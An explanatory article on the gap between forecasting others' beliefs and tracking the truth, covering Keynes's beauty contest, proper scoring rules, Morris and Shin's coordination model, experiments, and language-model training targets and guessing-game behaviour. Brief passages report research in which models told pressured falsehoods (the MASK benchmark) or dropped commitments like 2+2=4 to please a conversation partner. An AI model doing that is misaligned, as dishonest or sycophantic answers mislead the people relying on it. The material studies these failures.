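# When predicting what others believe diverges from tracking what is true

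## What is the difference between predicting beliefs and tracking the truth?

A predictor is a person or program that gives an estimate and is scored on it. The target is the quantity the estimate is scored against, such as tomorrow's rainfall, a share price or the answer someone will give to a survey. Ground truth is the actual state of whatever a statement or forecast is about, regardless of what anyone believes. A predictor whose target is the ground truth improves by learning more about the facts, while one whose target is what people say, pay or approve of improves by learning more about those people, including their mistakes. Since the 1930s, economists have studied the prediction of other people's opinions, mostly with financial markets in mind. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence because developers train language models (the programs behind chatbots) on text people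 wrote and ratings people gave.

### The beauty contest and orders of belief

The usual illustration comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the one whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. An entrant who wants to win can use her own taste only as a clue to everyone else's. The others are in the same position, so she does better still by guessing what they will guess. Keynes called this "the third degree", at which players anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he believed that some people practised the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

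In 2011 the American radio programme *Planet Money* tried a small version on its listeners, using three animal videos instead of the photographs. One group chose the animal they found cutest, and half chose the kitten. Another group chose the animal they thought most people would choose, and 76 per cent chose the kitten. If the two groups had similar tastes, at least a quarter of the second group chose the kitten despite finding another animal cuter.

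Economists sort such beliefs by order. A first-order belief is about the world. A higher-order belief is about what others believe, or about what others believe that others believe. In Keynes's example, an investor thinks that a share's future earnings justify a price of 30, but also that the market will value it at 20 in three months. Keynes wrote that it would not be sensible to pay 25 for it today. Even if the first-order belief is correct, it has no bearing on what the investor will get if he sells in three months, whereas his belief about other traders does. An investor with the same beliefs who meant to keep the share for its income would buy it at 25.

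Keynes called forecasting an asset's yield over its whole life "enterprise" and forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation". He considered the objection that a patient investor who ignores the crowd should get rich at its expense. He agreed that such investors exist and that it matters a great deal to a market whether they predominate. But he argued that they need more capital, cannot safely borrow as much, and look rash to the committees and boards that manage investment funds.

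The comparison with faces is imperfect because a railway eventually earns something, while there is no fact beyond the average preference for a face that the entrants could miss. The consensus about a railway (the average or majority belief of a group) can therefore be wrong, and a trader who predicts it perfectly will reproduce its error. Where the guesses settle when everyone reasons this way is a question about equilibrium in what game theorists call coordination games.

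### Scoring rules

Forecasters who give probabilities face a temptation of their own, which is to play to the scorer. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters who had either to ignore the official verification system or to let it do the forecasting for them, by "hedging" towards whatever scored well. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he proposed a score under which hedging does not pay. For a yes-or-no event the penalty is (q − y)², where q is the probability that the forecaster reports, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast costs 0 and the worst possible forecast costs 1. (Brier's own formula adds the squares for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The figures below use the halved version.)

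Let p be the forecaster's real probability for the event, the one she would act on if nobody were scoring her. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report q does not affect the last term. The squared term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so her best report is p. With p = 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 0, a flat "no".

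*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster actually believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, a forecaster with p = 0.3 would expect a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4q and would do best to report zero.

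The algebra is the same for any event, so a proper rule elicits a belief only about the event it scores. For example, a hypothetical survey asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. A forecaster is 99 per cent sure that the capital is Canberra, but she expects 60 per cent of respondents to say yes. If her task is to give the probability that a randomly chosen respondent will say yes, her best report is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0.01, her own probability that Sydney is the capital, would raise the expected penalty to about 0.59.

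Her report of 0.6 is an honest forecast of the survey, and it misleads only a reader who takes it for a forecast about Australia. If the public had known the geography, the two forecasts would have been nearly the same, and no one could tell from her score which one she was reporting.

### Training targets

AI developers use several kinds of target, and some lie much closer than others to the facts that a system's answers are about.

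*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how language models are first trained on human text. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Training then adjusts the model slightly so that the token the writer actually used would have received a higher probability. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists alongside the Brier score as a proper scoring rule. The model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by giving each continuation the real probability that a writer would produce it. That probability is a fact about writers, and it agrees with the facts about Louisiana to the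 extent that writers know where New Orleans is and are trying to say so. A model may well need to learn geography to predict what they write, but the penalty contains no separate term for getting the geography right.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings and does some of the rating itself. The model is therefore trained toward people's opinions, or a machine's estimate of them, and how far those opinions differ from the facts depends on the rater. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Her labels record what she thinks, and they are also accurate about the code unless it has a fault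 too subtle for her to find.

A market price also reflects belief, though often well-informed belief, because it summarises what traders expect. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains why market prices are attractive as training labels. A resolved event supplies only a yes or a no, and a model that learns to put 100 per cent on something that was uncertain at the time is probably not reasoning well. A market price supplies an estimate between the two, but it is hard for a model trained only on market predictions to surpass them.

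Some developers train a model to predict both beliefs and outcomes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that forecasts whether company takeovers will succeed. Its training targets blend the realised outcome with the probability implied by the market price seven days ahead. The market's weight is 0.3 when the deal is announced and shrinks to zero as the deal approaches resolution. If this is a simple weighted average, an outcome that occurred, and to which traders had given 60 per cent, would have a target of 0.88 at the start. In Keynes's terms, the market part of the target is speculation, forecasting where the market will stand next week, and the rest is enterprise, forecasting the outcome itself.

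Resolved outcomes are facts about the world. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win a presidential runoff. The model saw only information available before a cutoff date, and a separate resolver settled each question from later evidence. When the reward was based on the Brier score, where lower is better, the model's average score on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. For comparison, 28.5 per cent of those events happened, so a forecaster who always reported 0.285 would have scored 0.204. Training improved the forecasts, but much of the uncertainty remained.

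Turtel and colleagues also tried four other strictly proper rules. In theory, the same answer is best under all five, but the resulting models erred in different ways, so strict propriety alone does not determine what a finite amount of training will produce. The questions are resolved using news reports, so an uncorrected false report could still produce a false label.

Sometimes the outcome being forecast is what people will say. The exchange Kalshi runs markets on whether a given word will appear in the transcript of a company's earnings call, and *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) treats these as a forecasting task. Anyone can look up whether an executive said "recession", but that is a different fact from whether there is a recession. Similarly, a forecast of survey answers can be true or false, but it is not a forecast of the thing the survey asked about.

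That leaves answers that someone can check directly, such as the result of a sum or whether a program passes its tests. These are facts too, to the extent that the check covers them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather-reporting AI whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the check compares the AI's answers with its own station's readings, the best answer in a gale is "no wind". If only the target changes, so that the check uses another station's readings, the best answer is an estimate of the wind.

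### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty have separate meanings here, although people use them interchangeably in everyday speech. A belief is accurate if it matches the ground truth. Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time. They report a player offside, and the referee believes them and calls offside, but the player was onside. The referee was honest, but his belief was inaccurate and his call was not truthful. Now suppose he had believed the player was onside but called offside because he had taken a bribe, and the player really was offside. That call would be truthful but dishonest. Someone who checked only the calls against the video would rate the corrupt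 referee above the honest one.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that the usual truthfulness evaluations check only whether an output is correct, so a false answer could reflect either ignorance or dishonesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure accuracy and honesty separately. They pressured each model to make a false statement, then asked it about the same fact without pressure to establish what it believed. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

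Scoring against the truth can still encourage honesty. If a referee earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms, his best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely happened. The same reasoning supports proper scoring rules. If the home crowd replaced the video review, his best policy would be to call what the crowd believes it saw.

### What counts as a model's belief

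A language model can be honest only if it has beliefs. A working definition of a belief in a language model is an internal state that changes with the evidence for a proposition and guides both the model's answers and its actions. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked for the capital, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller in the south of France asks the way to the capital. Herrmann and Levinstein set stricter standards. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

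The definition affects how to interpret a score. The proof above assumes a forecaster who already has a probability p and wants the best expected result. Herrmann and Levinstein note that promising to pay a language model by Brier score cannot work the same way, because the model cannot receive the money. Training does use the score to adjust the model's parameters, but it scores only the number the model reports. Good forecasts are therefore some evidence of a belief-like state behind them, but they do not establish that the model has one.

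Whether models have beliefs at all is disputed. Some sceptics argue that a language model knows nothing, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. The reply seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have none.

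Behavioural tests have not settled whether language models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts much of what the most capable models answer and decide, but they grant that a sceptic could accept this result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found conversations in which models abandoned or suspended commitments as basic as 2 + 2 = 4 under social pressure and general sceptical argument, with no real evidence against them. A model that ends such a conversation by agreeing that the Earth is flat may never have had a belief on the subject, may have lost one, or may have kept its belief and said what the other party wanted to hear.

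## When does rewarding agreement pull people away from the truth?

Keynes's contest rewards only agreement, but most professional work rewards both agreement and accuracy. A bank's analyst does well if her forecast of a company's earnings proves accurate, but she also has reason to stay near the other analysts' forecasts, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong along with others. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built the standard model of this mixture, which can be used to calculate exactly how far the wish to agree moves a person's answer from her own best estimate.

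### A model with two signals

Let θ be the ground truth, here the company's earnings. Many analysts each report a number. They all see a public signal y, such as the company's own forecast, and each knows that the others see it. Each analyst also has a private signal x, perhaps from visiting the company's shops. Every signal equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

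An analyst's penalty has two parts. Her squared distance from θ counts with weight 1 − r, and her squared distance from the other analysts counts with weight r. The number r is her coordination motive, and it can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With squared penalties, her best report is a weighted average of the two things she is trying to hit:

report = (1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average report).

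Her estimate of θ weights each signal by its precision. Call it E:

E = (αy + βx) / (α + β).

Her estimate of the average report depends on what the others do. Suppose they all put weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on their private signals. In a large crowd the private errors cancel, so the average report is wy + (1 − w)θ. She does not know θ, so she puts E in its place, and her best report becomes

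(1 − r)E + r[wy + (1 − w)E] = rwy + (1 − rw)E.

Since E already contains y with weight α/(α + β), her total weight on the public signal is rw + (1 − rw)α/(α + β). In equilibrium nobody wants to change her report, so this total must equal w, the weight she expected the others to use. Solving for w gives

w = α / (α + β(1 − r)).

Morris and Shin prove that the model has no other equilibrium. If r were zero, the weight would be α/(α + β). The coordination motive therefore makes the analyst act as if the precision of her private signal were only β(1 − r), though she knows it is β.

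When the two signals are equally precise, the weight on the public signal, w, is 1/(2 − r), which equals 1/2 at r = 0, 2/3 at r = 0.5 and 10/11 at r = 0.9. Suppose the company forecasts earnings of 120 and the analyst's own research points to 100. Her best estimate is 110 whatever her incentives. She reports 110 if she cares only about accuracy, about 113 if agreement is half of what she cares about, and about 118 if it is nine tenths.

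Rewarding agreement can pull people away from the truth even when they all reason well, but only when they hold different pieces of evidence that others cannot see. If everyone knew θ, they would all report it and agree perfectly. If nobody had a private signal, they would all report y, which would also be the best estimate available.

In real groups, people care about matching some colleagues more than others. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) models these coordination motives as a network and finds that a person puts more weight on the public signal when she, her neighbours or their neighbours have stronger motives to coordinate. An analyst who cares only a little about agreement will therefore rely more on the company's forecast if the people she wants to match care a lot about agreement. Morris and Shin show that when people instead gain by differing from one another,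 they put too much weight on their private signals.

### What the pull costs

An analyst who puts weight w on the public signal has an average squared error of

w²/α + (1 − w)²/β.

If both precisions are 1, someone with only one signal has an average squared error of 1, and someone who combines both optimally has an error of 0.5. In equilibrium, the error is 0.56 at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 0.9. A moderate coordination motive therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, while a strong one removes most of the benefit of having a second signal.

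Morris and Shin use this error, with its sign reversed, as their measure of social welfare. They can do so because agreement in their model is a zero-sum contest: an analyst gains by being closer to the crowd than other people are, and her gain is their loss. They then ask whether a more precise public signal always reduces the error. Substituting the equilibrium weight gives

error = (α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

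A more precise public signal tells everyone more about θ, but it also draws them further from their private signals. Differentiating with respect to α shows that the second effect wins, so that the error rises, only if

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

If r is a half or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the condition cannot hold. For larger r it helps to rewrite the product:

(2r − 1)(1 − r) = 1/8 − 2(r − 3/4)².

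The product is at most 1/8, reached only at r = 3/4. So even in the worst case, a small improvement in the public signal does harm only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as it is. Eight times the precision means a typical error about 2.8 times smaller. Making private signals more precise, by contrast, always reduces the error.

When r = 3/4 and β = 1, the average squared error is 1 without a public signal. Adding a public signal of precision 1/8 raises the error to 1.33, and the signal's precision must reach 1/2 before the error falls back to 1.

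Many readers took the result as an argument against openness by central banks, whose announcements are obvious public signals in financial markets. In 2006 the economist Lars Svensson objected that the cases in which publishing does harm are unrealistic. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, set out his comparison between publishing a signal and publishing nothing. By the formula above, publishing is worse only if α is less than (2r − 1)β. Since r is below 1, this requires private information to be more precise than public information. But Romer and Romer had found in 2000 that public forecasts were better than private ones.

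Morris and Shin, with Hui Tong, replied the same year by dropping the assumption that private errors are independent. Analysts who read the same trade press, for example, tend to make the same mistakes. Cornand and Heinemann explain that when errors are correlated in this way, people put even more weight on the public signal, because it gives them another hint about what others believe, and that publishing it can do harm even when it is more precise than the private signals.

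Svensson's objection seems right about the original model, and the reply depends on changing that model. Others changed the measure of welfare. In a 2005 version by Michael Woodford, agreement has value for society as well as for the individual, and better public information always helps. But this dispute is about whether to publish information, and it doesn't change how much weight people give public information in equilibrium. In the original model, any coordination motive above zero makes reports less accurate than they could have been, however precise the public and private information are.

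Someone who sees only the average report is also misled by the error in the public signal, which, unlike the private errors, does not cancel out however many people report. Morris and Shin work out the weights that would make the average of n reports as accurate as possible. With 100 people and equally precise signals, each person should put 100/101 of the weight on her private signal and 1/101 on the public one. People who report their honest best estimates put 1/2 on each. Their average therefore already gives the public signal too much weight, and a motive to coordinate increases that weight further.

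### Averages of averages, and asset prices

In the same model, analysts' beliefs about each other's estimates are closer to the company's forecast than their own estimates are. Suppose true earnings are 100, the company forecasts 120, and that forecast is as precise as each analyst's private signal. The analysts' estimates then average 110. An analyst whose private signal was 100 estimates 110, so she expects the others' private signals to average 110. She knows they have also seen the forecast of 120, so she expects their estimates to average 115. If the analysts were asked to predict each other's guesses of the average estimate, their answers would average 117.5.

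The weight on the public signal is 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. In general the average expectation of order k is

(1 − μᵏ)y + μᵏθ, where μ = β/(α + β).

Since μ is less than 1, the truth drops out as k grows and only the public signal remains. By contrast, a single person's best forecast of her estimate tomorrow is her estimate today, even if she knows she will learn more by then. This is the law of iterated expectations. Morris and Shin point out that a group's average expectation does not follow this law when its members know different things. The equilibrium report in their model is a weighted average of beliefs of every order, with weight 1 − r on first-order beliefs, (1 − r)r on second-order beliefs, and so on. At r = 0.9, an analyst's own estimate of the earnings gets only a tenth of the weight in her report.

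Franklin Allen, Morris and Shin applied the idea to asset prices in 2006. Their paper doesn't need to assume that investors value agreement, because the timing of trades gives them a reason to coordinate. Gao (2007) explains the mechanism in *Keynesian Beauty Contest, Accounting Disclosure, and Market Efficiency*. Like Keynes's investor with a three-month horizon, each investor must sell before the firm's value becomes known, so she buys based on what she expects the next buyers to expect. Those buyers have seen the same public announcements, so the price moves away from the investors' own average opinion of the firm and towards the public signal.

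Gao solves a version with two rounds of trading, in which investors also learn from the price and random changes in the supply of shares keep the price from revealing everything. If every precision and the investors' tolerance for risk equal 1, Gao's formulas give the public signal a weight of 0.33 when investors hold the share until its value is revealed, and 0.58 when the first investors must sell early. So a price does not accurately measure what traders think an asset is worth, even when every trader is rational.

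Gao also proves that more precise public information always brings the price closer to the firm's value in this market, despite the bias. Gao's explanation is that investors overuse an announcement only because they expect others to use it, so they would ignore a useless one. This can't fully explain why the result differs from Morris and Shin's, because a useless public signal gets no weight in their model either. One difference is that Gao's market has a single resale before the payoff, whereas Morris and Shin's r can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the harm they found occurs only when r is above one half.

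### What people do in the laboratory

Cornand and Heinemann tested the equilibrium weights in an experiment published in 2014. A computer drew a number between 50 and 450 for each pair of randomly matched participants. Each participant saw a private hint about the number and an equally precise hint that both could see. For five rounds the experimenters paid participants only for guessing close to the number, and for ten rounds only for guessing close to their partner's guess. In the next 30 rounds they paid for both, with r set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in six sessions each.

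The table shows the average weight on the common hint in the later rounds, beside two predictions. The "one step" prediction is the best weight for someone who expects her partner simply to report a best estimate.

| Coordination motive r | Observed | One step | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
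| 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Participants moved towards the common hint as r rose, as the theory predicts, but they stopped well short of equilibrium. To reach equilibrium, a participant has to think that her partner is also leaning towards the common hint because he expects her to, and so on without end. Economists describe shorter chains as levels of reasoning. In this experiment, a level 1 participant reports her best estimate, a level 2 participant responds to a level 1 partner (the "one step" column), and a level 3 participant responds to a level 2 partner. The observed averages lie near level 2 or a little below it.

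Individual participants varied a good deal around these averages. At r = 0.75, only 3.1 per cent of participants used roughly the equilibrium weights in the second half of the rounds. A further 21.9 per cent weighted the two hints about equally, as if agreement did not matter, and 12.5 per cent ignored their private hint.

Shallow reasoning protects accuracy. Cornand and Heinemann show that if everyone reasons at level 2, a more precise public signal always reduces the average error. At level 3 it can increase the error, but publishing the signal is worse than silence only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the public one. With the mixture of types seen in the laboratory, better public information helped in every case they calculated. That result owed much to participants whose choices fitted no level. Without them, better public information did harm for some values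 of r above 0.75 when private signals were more than 20 times as precise.

In that experiment the two hints were equally good. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, varied the quality of the public hint with 108 participants in Lyon, who played in groups of six. The private hint was always within 10 of the hidden number, and the public hint was within 5, 10 or 20 of it. Each participant gave a best estimate of the number, then a second answer that earned more the closer it was to both the number and the rest of the group's answers. The table shows the average weight participants put on the public hint, followed by the weight predicted by theory.

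| Public hint | Best estimate | Second answer, r = 0.5 | Second answer, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 5 | 0.72 (theory 0.90) | 0.75 (0.95) | 0.86 (0.98) |
| within 10 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| within 20 | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.17) | 0.61 (0.41) |

People gave a precise public hint too little weight and a poor one too much, even in their first answer, where agreement earned them nothing. The distribution of the hints' errors explains part of this. Every error within the stated range was equally likely, so the best estimate often ignores the vaguer hint completely. A participant who used one fixed weight for the poor public hint would have done best with 0.2, which is closer than 0.10 to the observed 0.36.

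In every condition, participants' second answers were closer to the public hint than their first answers, so the motive to coordinate did affect them. Levels of reasoning explain most of the size of that shift, as long as the calculation starts from participants' own estimates rather than the correct ones. That calculation puts their reasoning somewhere between level 1 and level 4.

This makes the earlier experiment less reassuring. When the public hint was poor and r was 0.85, participants gave it a weight of 0.61, well above the 0.41 they should have given it even in equilibrium. Limited reasoning had reduced the effect of rewarding agreement, but misjudged precision more than offset that reduction. Both experiments paid people to agree about an arbitrary number, so they measure how people respond to the incentive, not how strong it is outside the laboratory.

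*Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* (2024) uses more than twenty years of economist Robert Shiller's investor confidence surveys, which ask investors what they think other investors believe about the US stock market. Those beliefs gave investors substantial reasons to speculate, including reasons to buy into a market they considered overvalued. The surveys record motives but do not provide a value of r.

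The study then models a market in which some speculators wrongly believe that less sophisticated investors are driving prices. Their speculation makes the market overreact more, and the overreaction persists because nobody reasons far enough to see through it. Limited reasoning makes prices worse here, whereas it made reports better in Cornand and Heinemann's calculations. The effect seems to depend on where the reasoning stops. A participant who ignores other people's wish to agree stays closer to her own evidence, while a speculator who thinks everyone else is a step behind has a reason to trade against her own view of what the market is worth.

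### Language models in guessing games

Researchers have tried to measure how deeply language models expect others to reason, usually with a simpler contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random picks average 50, so someone who expects random play should guess 33, someone who expects 33 should guess 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. The game has no θ to estimate, so it tests only how players predict each other.

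In the classic experiments, people guessed well above zero; Rosemarie Nagel's students averaged about 37 in 1995. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave the same games to five language models from 2024, describing the original opponents to each model and running each game 50 times. All the models except Llama, the smallest release in its family, guessed lower than people had. The researchers conclude that language models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

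Guessing lower than people do isn't necessarily a mistake, because a winning guess has to be below the average. The table also shows the guess that would have hit the target exactly if one player had joined 17 people who guessed the human average.

| Opponents | Human average | On target | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
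| Undergraduates | 36.7 | 24.0 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.2 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference audiences | 19.0 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

Four of the five models guessed too low against the undergraduates, as if they overestimated how many steps of reasoning the students took, but three of those four guessed too high against the economics students. The overestimate of opponents' reasoning is clearest for the game theorists, who know that the equilibrium is zero but don't expect everyone to play it. The finding therefore holds only for some audiences. Low guesses are also hard to interpret because the prompt described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents. A low guess could reflect the model's view of its opponents or an attempt to play as one of them.

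Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, left out the role-play and varied only the opponents. In 4,200 trials, 28 models played against "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Seven of the older or smaller models did not consistently distinguish between these opponents. Among the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. A guess of 20 is on target if people average about 30, close to the economics students' average, so these models were not far wrong about people in general.

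Kim interprets the gap between 20 and 0 as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from their training text that computers are logical and that the logical answer is zero. Either way, the models' expectation about machines was roughly correct. Against other AIs, the 21 models' typical guesses averaged 5.4, so the best guess would have been about 4.

Models trained to work through a problem before answering take more steps of strategic reasoning. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) collected 100 answers from each of six models and estimated the average number of reasoning steps behind them. The estimate was 4.4 steps for OpenAI's o1 and 2.4 for the older GPT-4. Kader and Lee describe deeper reasoning as outperforming human subjects. That may be true of the reasoning itself, but a player who takes four steps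 against people who take one or two will guess too low and lose to someone who has judged them better.

The models also probably do not work out the depth afresh each time. When Kader and Lee changed the target from two thirds of the average to four thirds, so that the same logic leads up to 100 instead of down to 0, o1's estimated depth fell to about one step and the other five models' to zero. Kader and Lee suggest that the downward version appeared many times in the models' training text. In a less familiar game, players ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. People averaged about three steps in this game, more than any of the models.

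Greater capability does not reliably make a model a better stand-in for people. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared two Claude models with 298 people in a two-player guessing game. The smaller model, in its most elaborate set-up, came within 0.02 reasoning levels of the human average, while the larger one never came closer than 0.95. With two players the lower guess always wins, so a player can safely choose zero without predicting the opponent's guess. Yet only 12 per cent of the students and 38 per cent of the professionals in the sample chose it.

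If models recall a depth of reasoning along with the name of the game, they should be slow to revise it when other players turn out to be different from what the models expected. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for such revision in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the game, four players decide over ten rounds how much to pay into a common pot. People typically start by paying in about half their money, then cut back as they see others holding back. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that the models do not update their beliefs about the other players during a game.

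Kader and Lee's repeated games seem to support the opposite conclusion. After each round they told the models the average and the target, and over ten rounds every model moved towards the equilibrium, even in the four-thirds version, which most of them had got wrong at the first attempt. They used larger commercial models and a different game, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. But their result is weak evidence that the models were revising their beliefs about their opponents, because a player who guessed two thirds of the last average would also move towards zero.

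## When does a forecaster score better by modelling beliefs than by modelling facts?

The analysts in Morris and Shin's model belong to the crowd whose average they want to match. A forecaster can also predict a crowd's beliefs from outside it, as a language model does when it is trained to predict a market price. An outside forecaster has no reason to care about agreeing with the crowd, but her best forecast of its belief can still differ from her best estimate of the truth.

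A forecaster scores better by modelling beliefs than by modelling facts when her target is a belief and the believers share an error that she can at least partly predict. Under a squared-error penalty, her best forecast of a crowd's belief is her best estimate of the truth plus her best estimate of the crowd's error. If she expects that error to be zero on average, her forecast of the belief is the same as her forecast of the truth. Mistakes that people make independently cancel in a large crowd's average, and a shared mistake doesn't change her forecast if she can't tell its direction. She might be able to tell because she has evidence that the crowd lacks, or because the crowd keeps making the same kind of mistake, as when people name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

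### A forecaster outside the crowd

The model with two signals shows how much this matters. As before, θ is the company's true earnings, y is the company's own forecast, with precision α, and each analyst also has a private signal with precision β. In a large crowd, the analysts' honest estimates average

c = (αy + βθ) / (α + β).

The outside forecaster sees y and has a signal of her own, z, with precision γ. She knows nothing else about θ (statisticians call this a flat prior), so her best estimate of it is

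E = (αy + γz) / (α + γ).

To forecast c, she puts E in place of the θ she doesn't know:

C = (αy + βE) / (α + β).

Suppose all three precisions are 1, the company forecasts 120, and an analyst's own research points to 100. E, her estimate of the company's earnings, puts a weight of 1/2 on the company's forecast, so she should submit 110 if the target is earnings. C, her estimate of the analysts' average estimate, puts a weight of 3/4 on the forecast, so she should submit 115 if the target is that average. The difference of 5 is her estimate of the analysts' shared error.

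The table gives her expected squared error for each combination of target and submission.

| Target | She submits E, her estimate of the truth | She submits C, her forecast of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, θ | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Analysts' average, c | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The 0.5 is her remaining uncertainty about θ, which is 1/(α + γ). The consensus moves only half as far as θ does, so her uncertainty about it is a quarter as large. Submitting the wrong forecast adds the average squared gap between E and C, which is

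αγ / ((α + β)²(α + γ)).

Here the penalty rises by 0.125 for either target. That doubles it when the target is the consensus but raises it by only a quarter when the target is earnings, because the consensus is easier to predict.

A forecaster who knows more may not do well on both targets, because the extra penalty grows with γ, as the next table shows for α = β = 1.

| Precision of her own signal, γ | Error against c if she submits C | Error against c if she submits E |
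|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal of her own) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| perfect knowledge | 0 | 0.25 |

If the public signal is exactly as precise as the analysts' private ones, someone who knows the earnings exactly and reports them gets the same score as someone who repeats the company's forecast. If the public signal is more precise, a truthful forecaster's score gets worse as she learns more. With a precision of α = 4 for the public signal and β = 1 for the private ones, her error against the consensus rises from 0.01 when she has no signal of her own to 0.16 when she knows the earnings exactly. When she is scored against what others believe, knowing more about the facts improves her score only if she uses that knowledge to estimate how wrong they are.

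If a crowd already has all of a forecaster's evidence and uses it correctly, then by the law of iterated expectations she expects no error from the crowd. Her forecast of what the crowd will believe is therefore the same as her forecast of the truth. So a market price would be a perfectly safe training label only for a model that could never have beaten the market.

### What a market price measures

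A share's price can differ from its holders' beliefs because they plan to resell. Contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events, pay out on a fixed date, so a trader can wait for the payout instead of reselling. But the economist Charles Manski argued in 2006 that the price of such a contract need not equal the traders' average belief. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) repeats his warning that prices only narrow down what that average could be.

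In a small market, a contract pays a dollar if an event happens, and a hundred traders have a dollar each. Sixty of them think the event has a probability of 65 per cent, and forty think 10 per cent. Each trader spends the whole dollar on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 60 cents, the sixty optimists buy 100 contracts on the event, and the forty pessimists buy 100 contracts against it at 40 cents. The two sides buy equal numbers of contracts, so the price stays at 60 cents, although the average belief is 43 per cent.

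In this model, traders bet everything they have, and the price equals the share of the money held by people who think the event is more likely than the price implies. A price of 60 cents is therefore compatible with any average belief between 36 and 84 per cent. If traders are instead cautious in the way economists call logarithmic utility, the price equals their average belief weighted by wealth. Real traders presumably fall somewhere between, so a forecasting model that learns to predict prices has not learned the event's probability or exactly what people think it is.

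### Noise and bias in training targets

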